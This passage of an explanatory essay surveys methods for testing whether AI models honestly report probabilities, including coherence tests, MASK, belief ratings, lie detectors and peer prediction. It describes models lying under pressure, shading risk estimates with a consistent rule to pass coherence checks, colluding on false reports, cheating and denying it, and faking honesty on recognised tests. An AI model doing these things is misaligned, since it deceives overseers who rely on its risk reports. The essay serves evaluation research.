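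If the same process affected both ends of an interval, it could turn coherent beliefs into reported intervals that incur a sure loss. For example, honest intervals of 0.20 to 0.30 for each of four cases would become 0.26 to 0.34, and the lower probabilities would add up to 1.04, which is more than 1. An evaluator who saw only the answers could not distinguish this from the deliberate pull towards the middle described earlier.

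In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts offer a rival explanation of the human pattern. They propose that people reason according to probability theory but with random noise. If each sample has a probability d of being miscounted, the average report is (1 − 2d)θ + d, which is the same 0.8θ + 0.1 when d = 0.1. Like the Bayesian Sampler, this theory involves no motive to mislead. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler for language models but acknowledge that the answers they collected fit both theories.

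The Bayesian Sampler also predicts how much single answers vary. With the same values and θ = 0.5, their standard deviation is about 0.14. Averaging many answers removes this variation but leaves the bias towards 0.5. In the experiment, the larger models were more consistent and varied less, but none was perfectly coherent. All four models are now several generations old.

### Misread negations and the wording of questions

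A model that overlooks the word "not" gives an event and its negation almost the same probability. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) presents a program that asks a model about a hypothesis and its negation and resolves any contradiction between the answers. The program builds each negation mechanically from a logical formula, and the paper leaves negation in ordinary language as a harder problem. An evaluator who writes dual questions in English faces that problem. Nearly identical high answers, such as 0.90 for a claim and 0.88 for its negation, are one warning sign that the model missed the "not".

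Sometimes consistent reports look inconsistent because the measurement is wrong. Dragonevskiy discarded a first set of results because one of the answer options was a Cyrillic letter that also begins the Russian word for "true", and this had inverted the recorded answers. A check for unclear answers missed the problem, which was found only because the same statements seemed to have very different probabilities in different question formats.

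Words for probability can create contradictions too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on such words and measured how far the numbers for opposites, such as "likely" and "unlikely", were from summing to 100%. If a model takes "likely" to mean 70% and "unlikely" to mean 20%, an evaluator who translates its verbal answers into numbers will find a 10-point gap that has nothing to do with the model's beliefs.

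A deeper problem is that the probability people give depends on how the question describes the event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler made this the basis of a theory in *Support Theory* (1994). Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Dividing a description into parts usually increases its support. "Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" tends to seem more likely than "homicide", because the longer description reminds people of possibilities they might have overlooked.

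Suppose a system's failure must have one of four causes, each with a support of 1. When someone judges the probability of one cause against "some other cause", the other three together may receive half the support they would have if listed separately. The judged probability is then 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The same is true of each cause, so the four probabilities add up to 1.6. But the probabilities of a cause and its negation still add up to 1, because both are shares of the same total support.

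Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found this pattern in people with no reason to mislead anyone. They asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to consider students who were each majoring in one of four social sciences, and to give the probability of each major based on one course the student had taken. 108 of the 115 gave probabilities that added up to more than 1. The totals were higher for courses that fit all four majors well, such as statistics, than for courses that fit them poorly, such as modern physics. Evidence that supports every possibility can make honest people less coherent. Earlier studies also found totals above 1 among physicians and options traders.

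Psychologists use the term "subadditivity" when the probabilities someone gives for the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give for the whole. Lower probabilities with this pattern would violate superadditivity. The direction of a violation is informative because support theory and the Bayesian Sampler both predict that the probabilities given for separate causes of failure will add up to more than the probability given for failure as a whole. If a model understates the probability of each cause but leaves its answer for failure as a whole unchanged, the sum will be too low, which neither theory explains.

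However, if a model understates only the probability of failure as a whole, the violation goes in the same direction as the innocent one. The innocent effect can also hide shading of the probabilities of the separate causes, and so could Jev's lean towards "yes".

### Different contexts, different views

The first premise, that honest reports express one state of belief, is doubtful for a system trained on text by millions of people who disagree. Dragonevskiy's paper, a single-author preprint from September 2026, includes a theorem about this. Suppose half of the training text comes from people who assert a claim and half from people who deny it. Each group is consistent, but the first writes formally 70% of the time and informally 30% of the time, while the second does the reverse.

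A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after an informal one. A bettor can buy a ticket on the claim for 0.30 in one context, sell it for 0.70 in the other, and gain 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove this inconsistency, because both probabilities are correct predictions of what the authors would write.

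One could argue that the model is being rational, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that people choose the style of their questions freely, so style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. Training rewards accurate imitation, but users need answers that do not depend on phrasing. Whether or not the model is being rational, it can contradict itself without intending to mislead.

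Dragonevskiy also measured contradictions in four small open models, using 600 groups of related statements about real facts and invented cases. When all the questions in a group had the same format, each model's median arbitrage profit was between 0 and 0.024, below the 0.05 that Dragonevskiy had set in advance as the minimum worth pursuing.

The contradictions were larger when the same statement appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average profit was 0.151 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and 0.064 for the one with 7 billion. The profit was above 0.25, meaning the two probabilities differed by more than 0.5, for 25% of statements with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.

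The 7-billion-parameter model's contradictions were concentrated in certain subjects. In bets on negations and paraphrases, the median profit was almost zero for capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy thinks this happened because the model was unsure of the heights and lengths. If so, questions about an untested AI system should produce many innocent contradictions, because models are likely to be unsure of those answers too. The results fit the theorem, but Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern after seeing the data and does not treat it as a test of the theorem.

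Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole group of questions and testing coherence only within that role. It isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. An evaluator who uses separate sessions can do this by keeping the instructions, language and format the same in each. This makes the first premise more plausible, but it also gives a dishonest model a stable context in which to repeat the same false view.

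### From consistency to honesty

Passing a coherence test is weaker evidence about honesty than failing one. Honest reports by a rational reporter are coherent, but it does not follow that coherent reports are honest, just as a four-legged animal is not necessarily a dog.

The smallest and largest probabilities in any non-empty set of distributions satisfy every coherence condition, whether or not anyone believes the set. Suppose one model believes that the risk of failure is 0.02 to 0.12, and another believes that it is 0.20 to 0.30 but answers from the first model's set. Both models give the same answers and get the same test result.

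Dragonevskiy's example is a "coherent flat-earther", whose beliefs about the planet are false, but a bettor can't exploit them for a guaranteed profit. The flat-earther is sincere, but a geographer who gave the same answers as a joke would also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that the answers are sincere.

A pass on dual questions may be less informative still, because asking for a number can itself make the answers consistent. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) argues that people who give a numerical probability in effect divide a 100-point scale between two hypotheses. This draws their attention to the alternative, so they weigh the evidence for both more evenly. Their two numbers can add up to 100 even if their feelings of certainty about the two hypotheses do not balance in this way.

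### How hard it is to keep a false story consistent

The best defence of coherence tests is that dishonest models will often fail them. A model has no record of its earlier answers in each new session, so it has to arrive at the same false view again. If the evaluator asks dozens of linked questions, one missed connection is enough to cause a contradiction.

But a model does not need to remember its answers if it follows a suitable rule. For example, it could multiply the probability of every kind of failure by 0.4 and give the remainder to "no failure":

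| Outcome | Honest interval | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Malfunction | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Any failure | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| No failure | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The reported intervals are coherent because the rule turns each probability distribution in the honest credal set into another probability distribution. The model can apply the rule in any session and to any finer division of the causes.

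The defence is stronger for questions with a less obvious connection to failure. Suppose the same model thinks the company would recall the system with probability 0.80 after a dangerous failure and 0.02 otherwise. Its honest interval for a recall is about 0.14 to 0.22. If it applies the rule to failure but answers all the questions about recalls honestly, its figures contradict each other. A failure probability of at most 0.10 implies a recall probability of at most 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098, but the model has reported at least 0.14. To avoid this contradiction, the model has to recognise that the recall question is partly about failure, and more capable models should be better at seeing such connections.

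No published experiment appears to have compared how often honest and deliberately shaded probabilities fail a coherence test, so the existing evidence is indirect. The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested contradicted themselves even without a reason to mislead, and more so when the questions were tightly connected. This suggests that any view, whether honest or false, is hard to keep consistent across sessions. A failure would count against honesty only if false views were harder to keep consistent than honest ones. They could be easier, since a simple story such as "the system is very safe" may be easier to reproduce than a complicated and uncertain view.

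### Training a model to pass

Developers can also train a model to satisfy the conditions, as Matta and colleagues did. Dragonevskiy's experiments show what else such training can change. The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training penalised the model for each guaranteed profit that an imaginary bettor found in its probabilities for negations and for the same statement in different formats. The model also learned to answer factual questions.

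In the first experiment, the penalty reduced the median profit from negations from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four runs achieved this with probabilities that no longer tracked the truth, and did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this either by giving every statement a probability of about 0.5 or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but bore little relation to the facts.

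The second experiment added a Brier penalty for statements whose truth was already known. Over ten runs, the median profit from negations fell to 0.0015, and the average profit from differences between formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained only on factual questions. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

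Another set of runs kept the penalty based on known answers but removed the one based on the bettor. Answers to statements and their negations still became more consistent, but much less so, and differences between formats did not shrink. The bettor penalty therefore makes the answers agree with each other, while the known-answer penalty makes them more accurate.

The repair was less reliable at first in the 7-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. In a small follow-up with different settings, none of four runs had such a drop.

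Before this training, the larger model's median profit within one format was 0.0001, partly because of its near-maximal confidence. On a scale where 0 means a probability of 0.5 and 1 means complete certainty, even the 10th percentile of its confidence scores was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. SmolLM3, a model from a different family, was confident about real facts and much less confident about invented ones, so larger models need not all behave this way.

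Dragonevskiy left intervals for later work. The paper conjectures that combining bettors with questions that have known answers would make each interval's width match the model's actual uncertainty, but no experiment tested this. Without known answers, a model that gives intervals can also satisfy the bettor by answering "0 to 1".

None of these penalties rewards a model for reporting its beliefs about questions that nobody can check. Training on known answers encourages accuracy on those questions, and coherence extends that accuracy only to logically connected questions. A fact about rivers, for example, doesn't constrain the probability that a new AI system will fail. After such training, a model could answer accurately about rivers and still give consistent but dishonest answers about failure.

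### A precedent inside the model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses consistency to look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity instead of its answers. The researchers hoped to learn what a model knows even when its output is false, without using any correct answers.

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and creates two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its internal activity. They subtract the average activity for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" do not themselves give the two versions away. They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activity into a probability that each version is true. If these probabilities are p and q, the training tries to minimise

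(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term is the consistency condition for a claim and its negation. A probe could satisfy that condition by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence. The total is 0.25 when p = q = 0.5, and 0.01 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1.

On average, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. They argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

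*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this argument fails. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe can give p = 1 and q = 0 when the property is present, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it is absent. Both terms are then zero, so the probe gets the best possible score even if the property has nothing to do with truth. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that has the same score but sorts the questions in any chosen way.

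The theorems prove only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%, and many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answers she would give about companies on which she had not yet given an opinion.

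Alice's case most resembles that of a dishonest reporter. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what many different people believe, because this helps them predict text. Each person's beliefs may be consistent, so adding more consistency conditions would not identify which beliefs are the model's own. Burns has suggested that there may be only a few such sets of beliefs, which researchers could list and check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

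Later work suggests that consistency was not responsible for most of the original success. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with only one of the two terms on five datasets where the full method did well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. They add that one would expect any yes-or-no feature, not just truth, to be consistent under negation.

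*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method by grouping similar examples and adjusting each group separately, to reduce the influence of distracting features. But the problem persists. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods for drawing out what a model knows without correct answers for the task. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on questions of political values, which have no factual answer, as on maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that such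 failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they cannot check the answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task of comparing two items in which the human labels never contradicted one another, but only 60% were correct.

The parallel with contrast-consistent search is not exact. That method trains a probe to be consistent, so the probe's consistency is expected, whereas a model's interval answers may be consistent without such training. The conditions on intervals are also much stricter than the rule for a claim and its negation, and would rule out a random feature such as "banana", but not Alice, who could have a complete and coherent set of beliefs that the model does not share.

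### How far to change one's mind

How much a result should change an observer's confidence depends on how often honest and shading models fail the test. Nobody has measured these rates for intervals, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Before the test, an observer is 80% confident that a model is honest and 20% confident that it is shading. An honest model has a 10% chance of failing because of noise, wording and other innocent causes. A shading model has only a 30% chance of failing, since it often adjusts its related answers to match.

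Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are honest and 200 are shading. The test fails 80 of the honest models and 60 of the shading ones, so a model that fails has an 80/140, or about 57%, chance of being honest. Of the 860 models that pass, 720 are honest, or about 84%. The observer starts out 80% confident that a model is honest, so a failure lowers that confidence by about 23 percentage points, while a pass raises it by only about 4.

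Different assumptions can remove the effect or even reverse it:

| Assumed situation | Honest models that fail | Shading models that fail | Confidence in honesty after a failure | Confidence in honesty after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 30% | 57% | 84% |
| Honest models often misread the questions | 30% | 40% | 75% | 82% |
| Shading models tell a simple, consistent story | 10% | 5% | 89% | 79% |
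| Developers have trained both kinds to pass | 1% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, a failure makes honesty more likely, because honest models contradict themselves more often than shading ones. In the last row, the result does not change the probability of honesty, because dishonest models pass as often as honest ones. The test is then useless even if dishonest models sometimes fail.

Several failures from one model are not necessarily independent evidence. With the rates in the example, three independent failures would reduce the observer's confidence from 80% to about 13%. But if the model failed all three times because it misread the same negation, the second and third failures add no evidence, and confidence should stay at 57%. An evaluator can vary the wording and the kind of question to make it less likely that a single misunderstanding causes every failure.

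The neutral version of the paired test described earlier can help estimate the rate for honest models. The incentive version can help estimate it for shading models only if the evaluator knows the model is misreporting its beliefs.

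## Honesty tests that compare a model's statements with its own reported beliefs

Some honesty tests measure whether a model's answers change when it is given a reason to change them. The evaluator asks a question in a neutral setting and treats the answer as the model's belief, then gives the model a reason to answer differently and counts how often it does. Unlike coherence tests, which check a model's answers for conflicts with one another, these tests can expose a false story that is consistent, because the story differs from the answer given in the neutral setting. They rely on the beliefs a model reports, whereas contrast-consistent search is a method for finding beliefs in the model's internal activity.

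### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this idea into a test with 1,500 cases. Each case has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) Each also has a "pressure prompt", which puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, for instance in a press statement. The test then has four steps:

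1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In a neutral setting, the model answers a direct question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions.
3. Another language model reads every response and records which version of the proposition it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the true answer.

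The first comparison in step 4 measures honesty and the second measures accuracy. A model that believes the poverty rate was above 5% and writes a press statement denying it is accurate but dishonest.

If the model's neutral answers conflict with one another, Ren and colleagues conclude that it has no belief about the proposition, so its statement cannot count as a lie. MASK therefore uses a simple coherence test to determine whether there is a belief to compare with the statement. Larger models passed this test more often.

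Only the accuracy score uses the true answer, so the honesty comparison could in principle run on questions that nobody can answer. MASK, however, uses only verifiable facts. In some cases, the prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to give the user a false account. The evaluators then skip the neutral questions and compare the model's statement with the facts in the prompt instead of with a reported belief. These cases make up 27% of the set used for the public leaderboard, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*.

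In early 2025, Ren and colleagues listed lie rates for ten models, which ranged from 27% to 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that conflated accuracy with honesty would have ranked the models very differently.

Many newer models lie much less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's models, reports honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other models still do badly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for CWM, a programming model, and 88.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, counting only cases where the evaluators could identify what the model knew.

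GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's betting experiment. One model is not enough to establish that honesty and coherence are correlated, but researchers could compare the two scores across many models without designing a new test.

### Where a high MASK score can mislead

The leaderboard's score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief both count in the model's favour. According to Scale Labs, these together make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A model that evaded every question would score 100%, just as a model that answered "0 to 1" to everything would pass every coherence condition. The forum post *smarter models lie less* argues that more capable models now do better on MASK, but criticises this way of scoring. It also warns that a sufficiently capable model could recognise a fictional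 scenario and pretend to be honest.

A high MASK score may not carry over to other settings. In an exploratory check, *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, and found no significant link. GPT-5 scored high on MASK but was about average as an impostor. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest link, and deceiving opponents in a game that calls for it differs from lying to a user.

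A bigger limitation for risk estimates is that MASK does not measure degrees of belief. Suppose a model believes that the probability of a dangerous failure is 25% but tells the company it is 7%. Testing the model on the yes-or-no proposition that the failure will occur would not reveal the discrepancy, because both figures imply that the failure is unlikely.

The comparison also depends on a truthful answer in the neutral setting, because MASK records a model as honest if it gives the same false answer in both settings. Ren and colleagues checked their labels by removing the pressure and asking GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been honest, and its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. Other models may admit dishonesty less often. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks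 and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Belief in an answer and willingness to defend it

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each of their own answers in two ways. "Belief" is how likely the answer is to be correct. "Commitment" is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. Each rating is one of ten categories, such as "very likely incorrect", which the researchers convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. A sincere speaker's two ratings normally rise and fall together, but a liar may be ready to defend a claim they think is false.

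The questions came from three benchmarks: ThoughtCrime (100 ethical dilemmas with two options each), DeceptionBench (300 scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure) and MASK (334 cases). The main models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, all with open weights. Some prompts told the model to give a false answer. In the rest, any deception came from the model's response to the scenario.

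In one DeceptionBench scenario, a salesperson has to describe a counterfeit luxury product so that customers think it is authentic. Qwen suggested emphasising the product's resemblance to luxury goods without naming a brand. It rated its commitment to this answer at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05.

When the prompt asked for a false answer, average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model and benchmark. Commitment was higher and easier to change. On ThoughtCrime, an instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's average commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while its average belief stayed below 0.08. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

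Asad and colleagues measure how well low belief identifies deception using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Yang and colleagues used to compare wrong answers with right ones. Here, AUROC is the chance that a deceptive answer has a lower belief rating than a non-deceptive one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores reached 0.99 for instructed deception and 0.89 for uninstructed deception. The analysis behind the 0.99 pools answers to different prompts, so part of that score may come from differences between the prompts.

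The table covers Qwen and GLM on prompts that did not ask for a false answer. The ratings are averages under a neutral prompt. The AUROC also includes answers to a prompt that asked for a correct answer in a persuasive style.

| Model and benchmark | Belief: deceptive answers | Belief: other answers | Commitment: deceptive answers | Commitment: other answers | AUROC of low belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
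| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.884 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.864 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.716 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.825 |

Low commitment was a weaker signal, with scores of 0.732 and 0.723 for Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 also reported more commitment than belief for deceptive answers, and less commitment than belief for other answers. GPT-OSS-20B gave too few uninstructed deceptive answers for a reliable comparison.

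A model might rate its answer as false only because the prompt told it to write something false. Asad and colleagues therefore showed each model the question and its final answer in a fresh session, without the original instruction or ratings. Qwen and GLM reported an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 in deceptive answers they had given without being instructed to lie, and 0.77 to 0.81 in their other answers. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B still reported a belief of about 0.05 in their instructed lies on ThoughtCrime. On the other two benchmarks, removing the instruction usually raised belief in instructed lies, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

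Training Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical choices raised its commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.10 on DeceptionBench and MASK, but its reported belief in those answers hardly changed and stayed low. However, some models trained to answer falsely reported high belief in their false answers, which made the gap between commitment and belief a weaker sign of dishonesty.

The evaluation used an answer key, although asking for a belief rating does not require one. GPT-5-Nano labeled answers as deceptive or not using the question, the model's reasoning, the answer and the benchmark's reference answer. Human annotators agreed with 94% of the "deceptive" labels they checked, while three other AI judges agreed with GPT-5-Nano on 70% to 82% of responses. The AUROC therefore measures agreement with a judge that had the reference answers, and it could be lower where no such answers exist.

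Low belief would also be harder to interpret for risk estimates. A range such as "2% to 12%" is not simply true or false, so the evaluator would need a different question, perhaps how likely a careful expert with the same evidence would be to give a higher range. An honest model might also report low belief in its own estimate, for example when it gives a best guess about an untested system. A test that treats low belief as a sign of deception would penalise the model for its candour. A deceptive model could report high belief, and Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to manipulate the ratings.

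### Unrelated questions and other models' answers

In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to detect a model's lies from its answers to unrelated questions. After the model makes a doubtful claim, the evaluator asks it a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and a simple classifier uses only the pattern of answers to judge whether the model has just lied. The researchers train the classifier on conversations in which they already know whether the model lied. The method works only if lying about one subject changes how a model answers questions about others.

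In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four later detectors, including Did-You-Lie, which combines a follow-up question with a probe of the model's internal activity. They first used prompts to make 31 models lie, and all four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then used 13 models trained to lie, after verifying from those models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said.

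Three of the detectors did much worse on these models, though Did-You-Lie kept the most signal. The fourth, a judge that reads the model's reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. The study's design partly explains that figure, because the verification favoured models whose beliefs were easy to read in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

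Peer prediction compares a model's answers with those of other models, rather than with its own answers to other questions. Economists devised it for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can verify a report. It scores each report by how well that report helps predict another reporter's answer, which takes the place of the outcome that the scoring rules discussed earlier need.

Suppose two models study separate test records from a system that is equally likely to be risky or safe. Each model finds worrying signs with probability 0.8 if the system is risky and 0.2 if it is safe. If the first model finds worrying signs, the chance that the second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first finds none, the chance is 0.32.

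The evaluator turns the first model's report into one of these two forecasts and uses a Brier penalty to score it against the second model's report. If the second model is honest and the first has found worrying signs, the first model's expected penalty is about 0.218 for reporting them and about 0.347 for hiding them. The first model does best by being honest, even though nobody ever learns whether the system is risky.

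However, if both models always report that they found nothing, each receives a penalty of only 0.32², or about 0.102. Models with a shared reason to hide the danger could therefore get a lower penalty by agreeing on a false report than by telling the truth. Shared training data could also produce agreement unrelated to the evidence, as Kauk suspects happened with the models' estimates of extinction risk.

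### How the methods compare with interval coherence

The table sets out what each method requires and what it can detect.

| Method | Need for known answers | Need for a neutral baseline | Can it catch a false but consistent set of reports? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | For accuracy, and for honesty where the prompt supplies the facts | Yes | Yes, if the model states its actual belief in the neutral setting | Lie rates for dozens of models, on verifiable facts |
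| Belief ratings | None to ask for a rating, but Asad and colleagues used them to identify deception | No, although a fresh session can provide one | Yes, if the model admits that it doubts its answer | AUROCs of 0.716 to 0.884 for uninstructed deception by Qwen and GLM |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | Examples of known lies and honest answers, to train the classifier | No, beyond the honest examples used in training | Yes, if lying changes the model's other answers | Cooney and colleagues found that a related detector did much worse on models trained to lie |
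| Peer prediction | No | No, but it needs reports from other models | Only if the other models do not give the same false reports | The example above proves that honesty pays when the other model is honest, but not that real models would respond this way |
| Interval coherence | No | No | No | Proofs of what the conditions require, but no published test on deceptive models |

MASK works even if a model never contradicts itself within a session, but it needs one setting in which the model is honest. An interval coherence test doesn't need an honest setting, but it detects a false story only if the model tells it inconsistently.

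### Testing whether two credal sets overlap

An evaluator can combine the two by asking for intervals in a neutral setting and again with an incentive. Suppose the model in the previous section multiplies the probability of every kind of failure by 0.4 only when told that a high estimate will delay the system's release. In each setting, the evaluator asks about failure, its negation and its two separate cases, misuse and malfunction. In the neutral setting, the model gives misuse 0.05 to 0.10, malfunction 0.10 to 0.15 and failure 0.15 to 0.25. With the incentive, it gives failure 0.06 to 0.10 and changes its other answers to match.

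Both sets of answers are coherent, so the earlier paired test, which compares the size of violations in the two settings, would find no difference. But each set of answers defines a credal set. The evaluator can put all eight intervals into one linear program to test whether the two credal sets share a distribution.

Here the two credal sets share no distribution. Every distribution in the neutral set gives failure a probability of at least 0.15, while those in the incentive set give it at most 0.10. A bettor could buy a ticket on failure from the model for 0.10 in the incentive session, sell the same ticket back for 0.15 in the neutral session, and gain 0.05 whatever happens. The slack is 0.025, the smallest amount by which every interval must be widened at each end for one distribution to fit them all.

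The questions in the two sessions need not match. If the neutral session covers only misuse and malfunction, its answers still imply that failure has a probability of at least 0.15, which conflicts with an answer of 0.06 to 0.10 for failure in the incentive session.

With milder shading, the sets can overlap. If the model multiplied by 0.8 instead of 0.4, a distribution with 0.06 on misuse and 0.11 on malfunction would fit both sets of answers. The two intervals for overall failure separate only when the multiplier is below 0.6. The malfunction intervals separate below about 0.67, because the malfunction interval is narrower relative to its endpoints. With a multiplier of 0.65, only the malfunction question would reveal the change.

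A model can also pass this test by giving vacuous answers in the incentive session, because their credal set includes the whole neutral set. The evaluator therefore still has to compare the intervals' widths.

Before comparing the credal sets, the evaluator should check that each contains at least one distribution. If the neutral answers produce a sure loss, their set is empty and there is no single view to compare with. MASK treats inconsistent neutral answers in a similar way. If only the incentive answers produce a sure loss, the ordinary coherence test has already found a contradiction.

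As in the paired test, both prompts must contain the same evidence about the system. Even a mention of the engineers' confidence in the system could give a model an honest reason to lower its estimate of the risk. Ren and colleagues likewise avoided pressure prompts that claimed new evidence.

Random variation can also keep an honest model's credal sets from overlapping, especially if its intervals are too narrow. The evaluator can run the neutral version twice and count how often the two sets fail to overlap. The incentive matters only if it makes this failure more common than it is between the two neutral runs.

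The combined test doesn't require known answers, but it works only if the model is honest in at least one session. If the model multiplies by 0.4 in both settings, the two credal sets are identical and it passes. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the test on models with verified hidden beliefs, such as the 13 that Cooney and colleagues built, because they would already know the honest answers.
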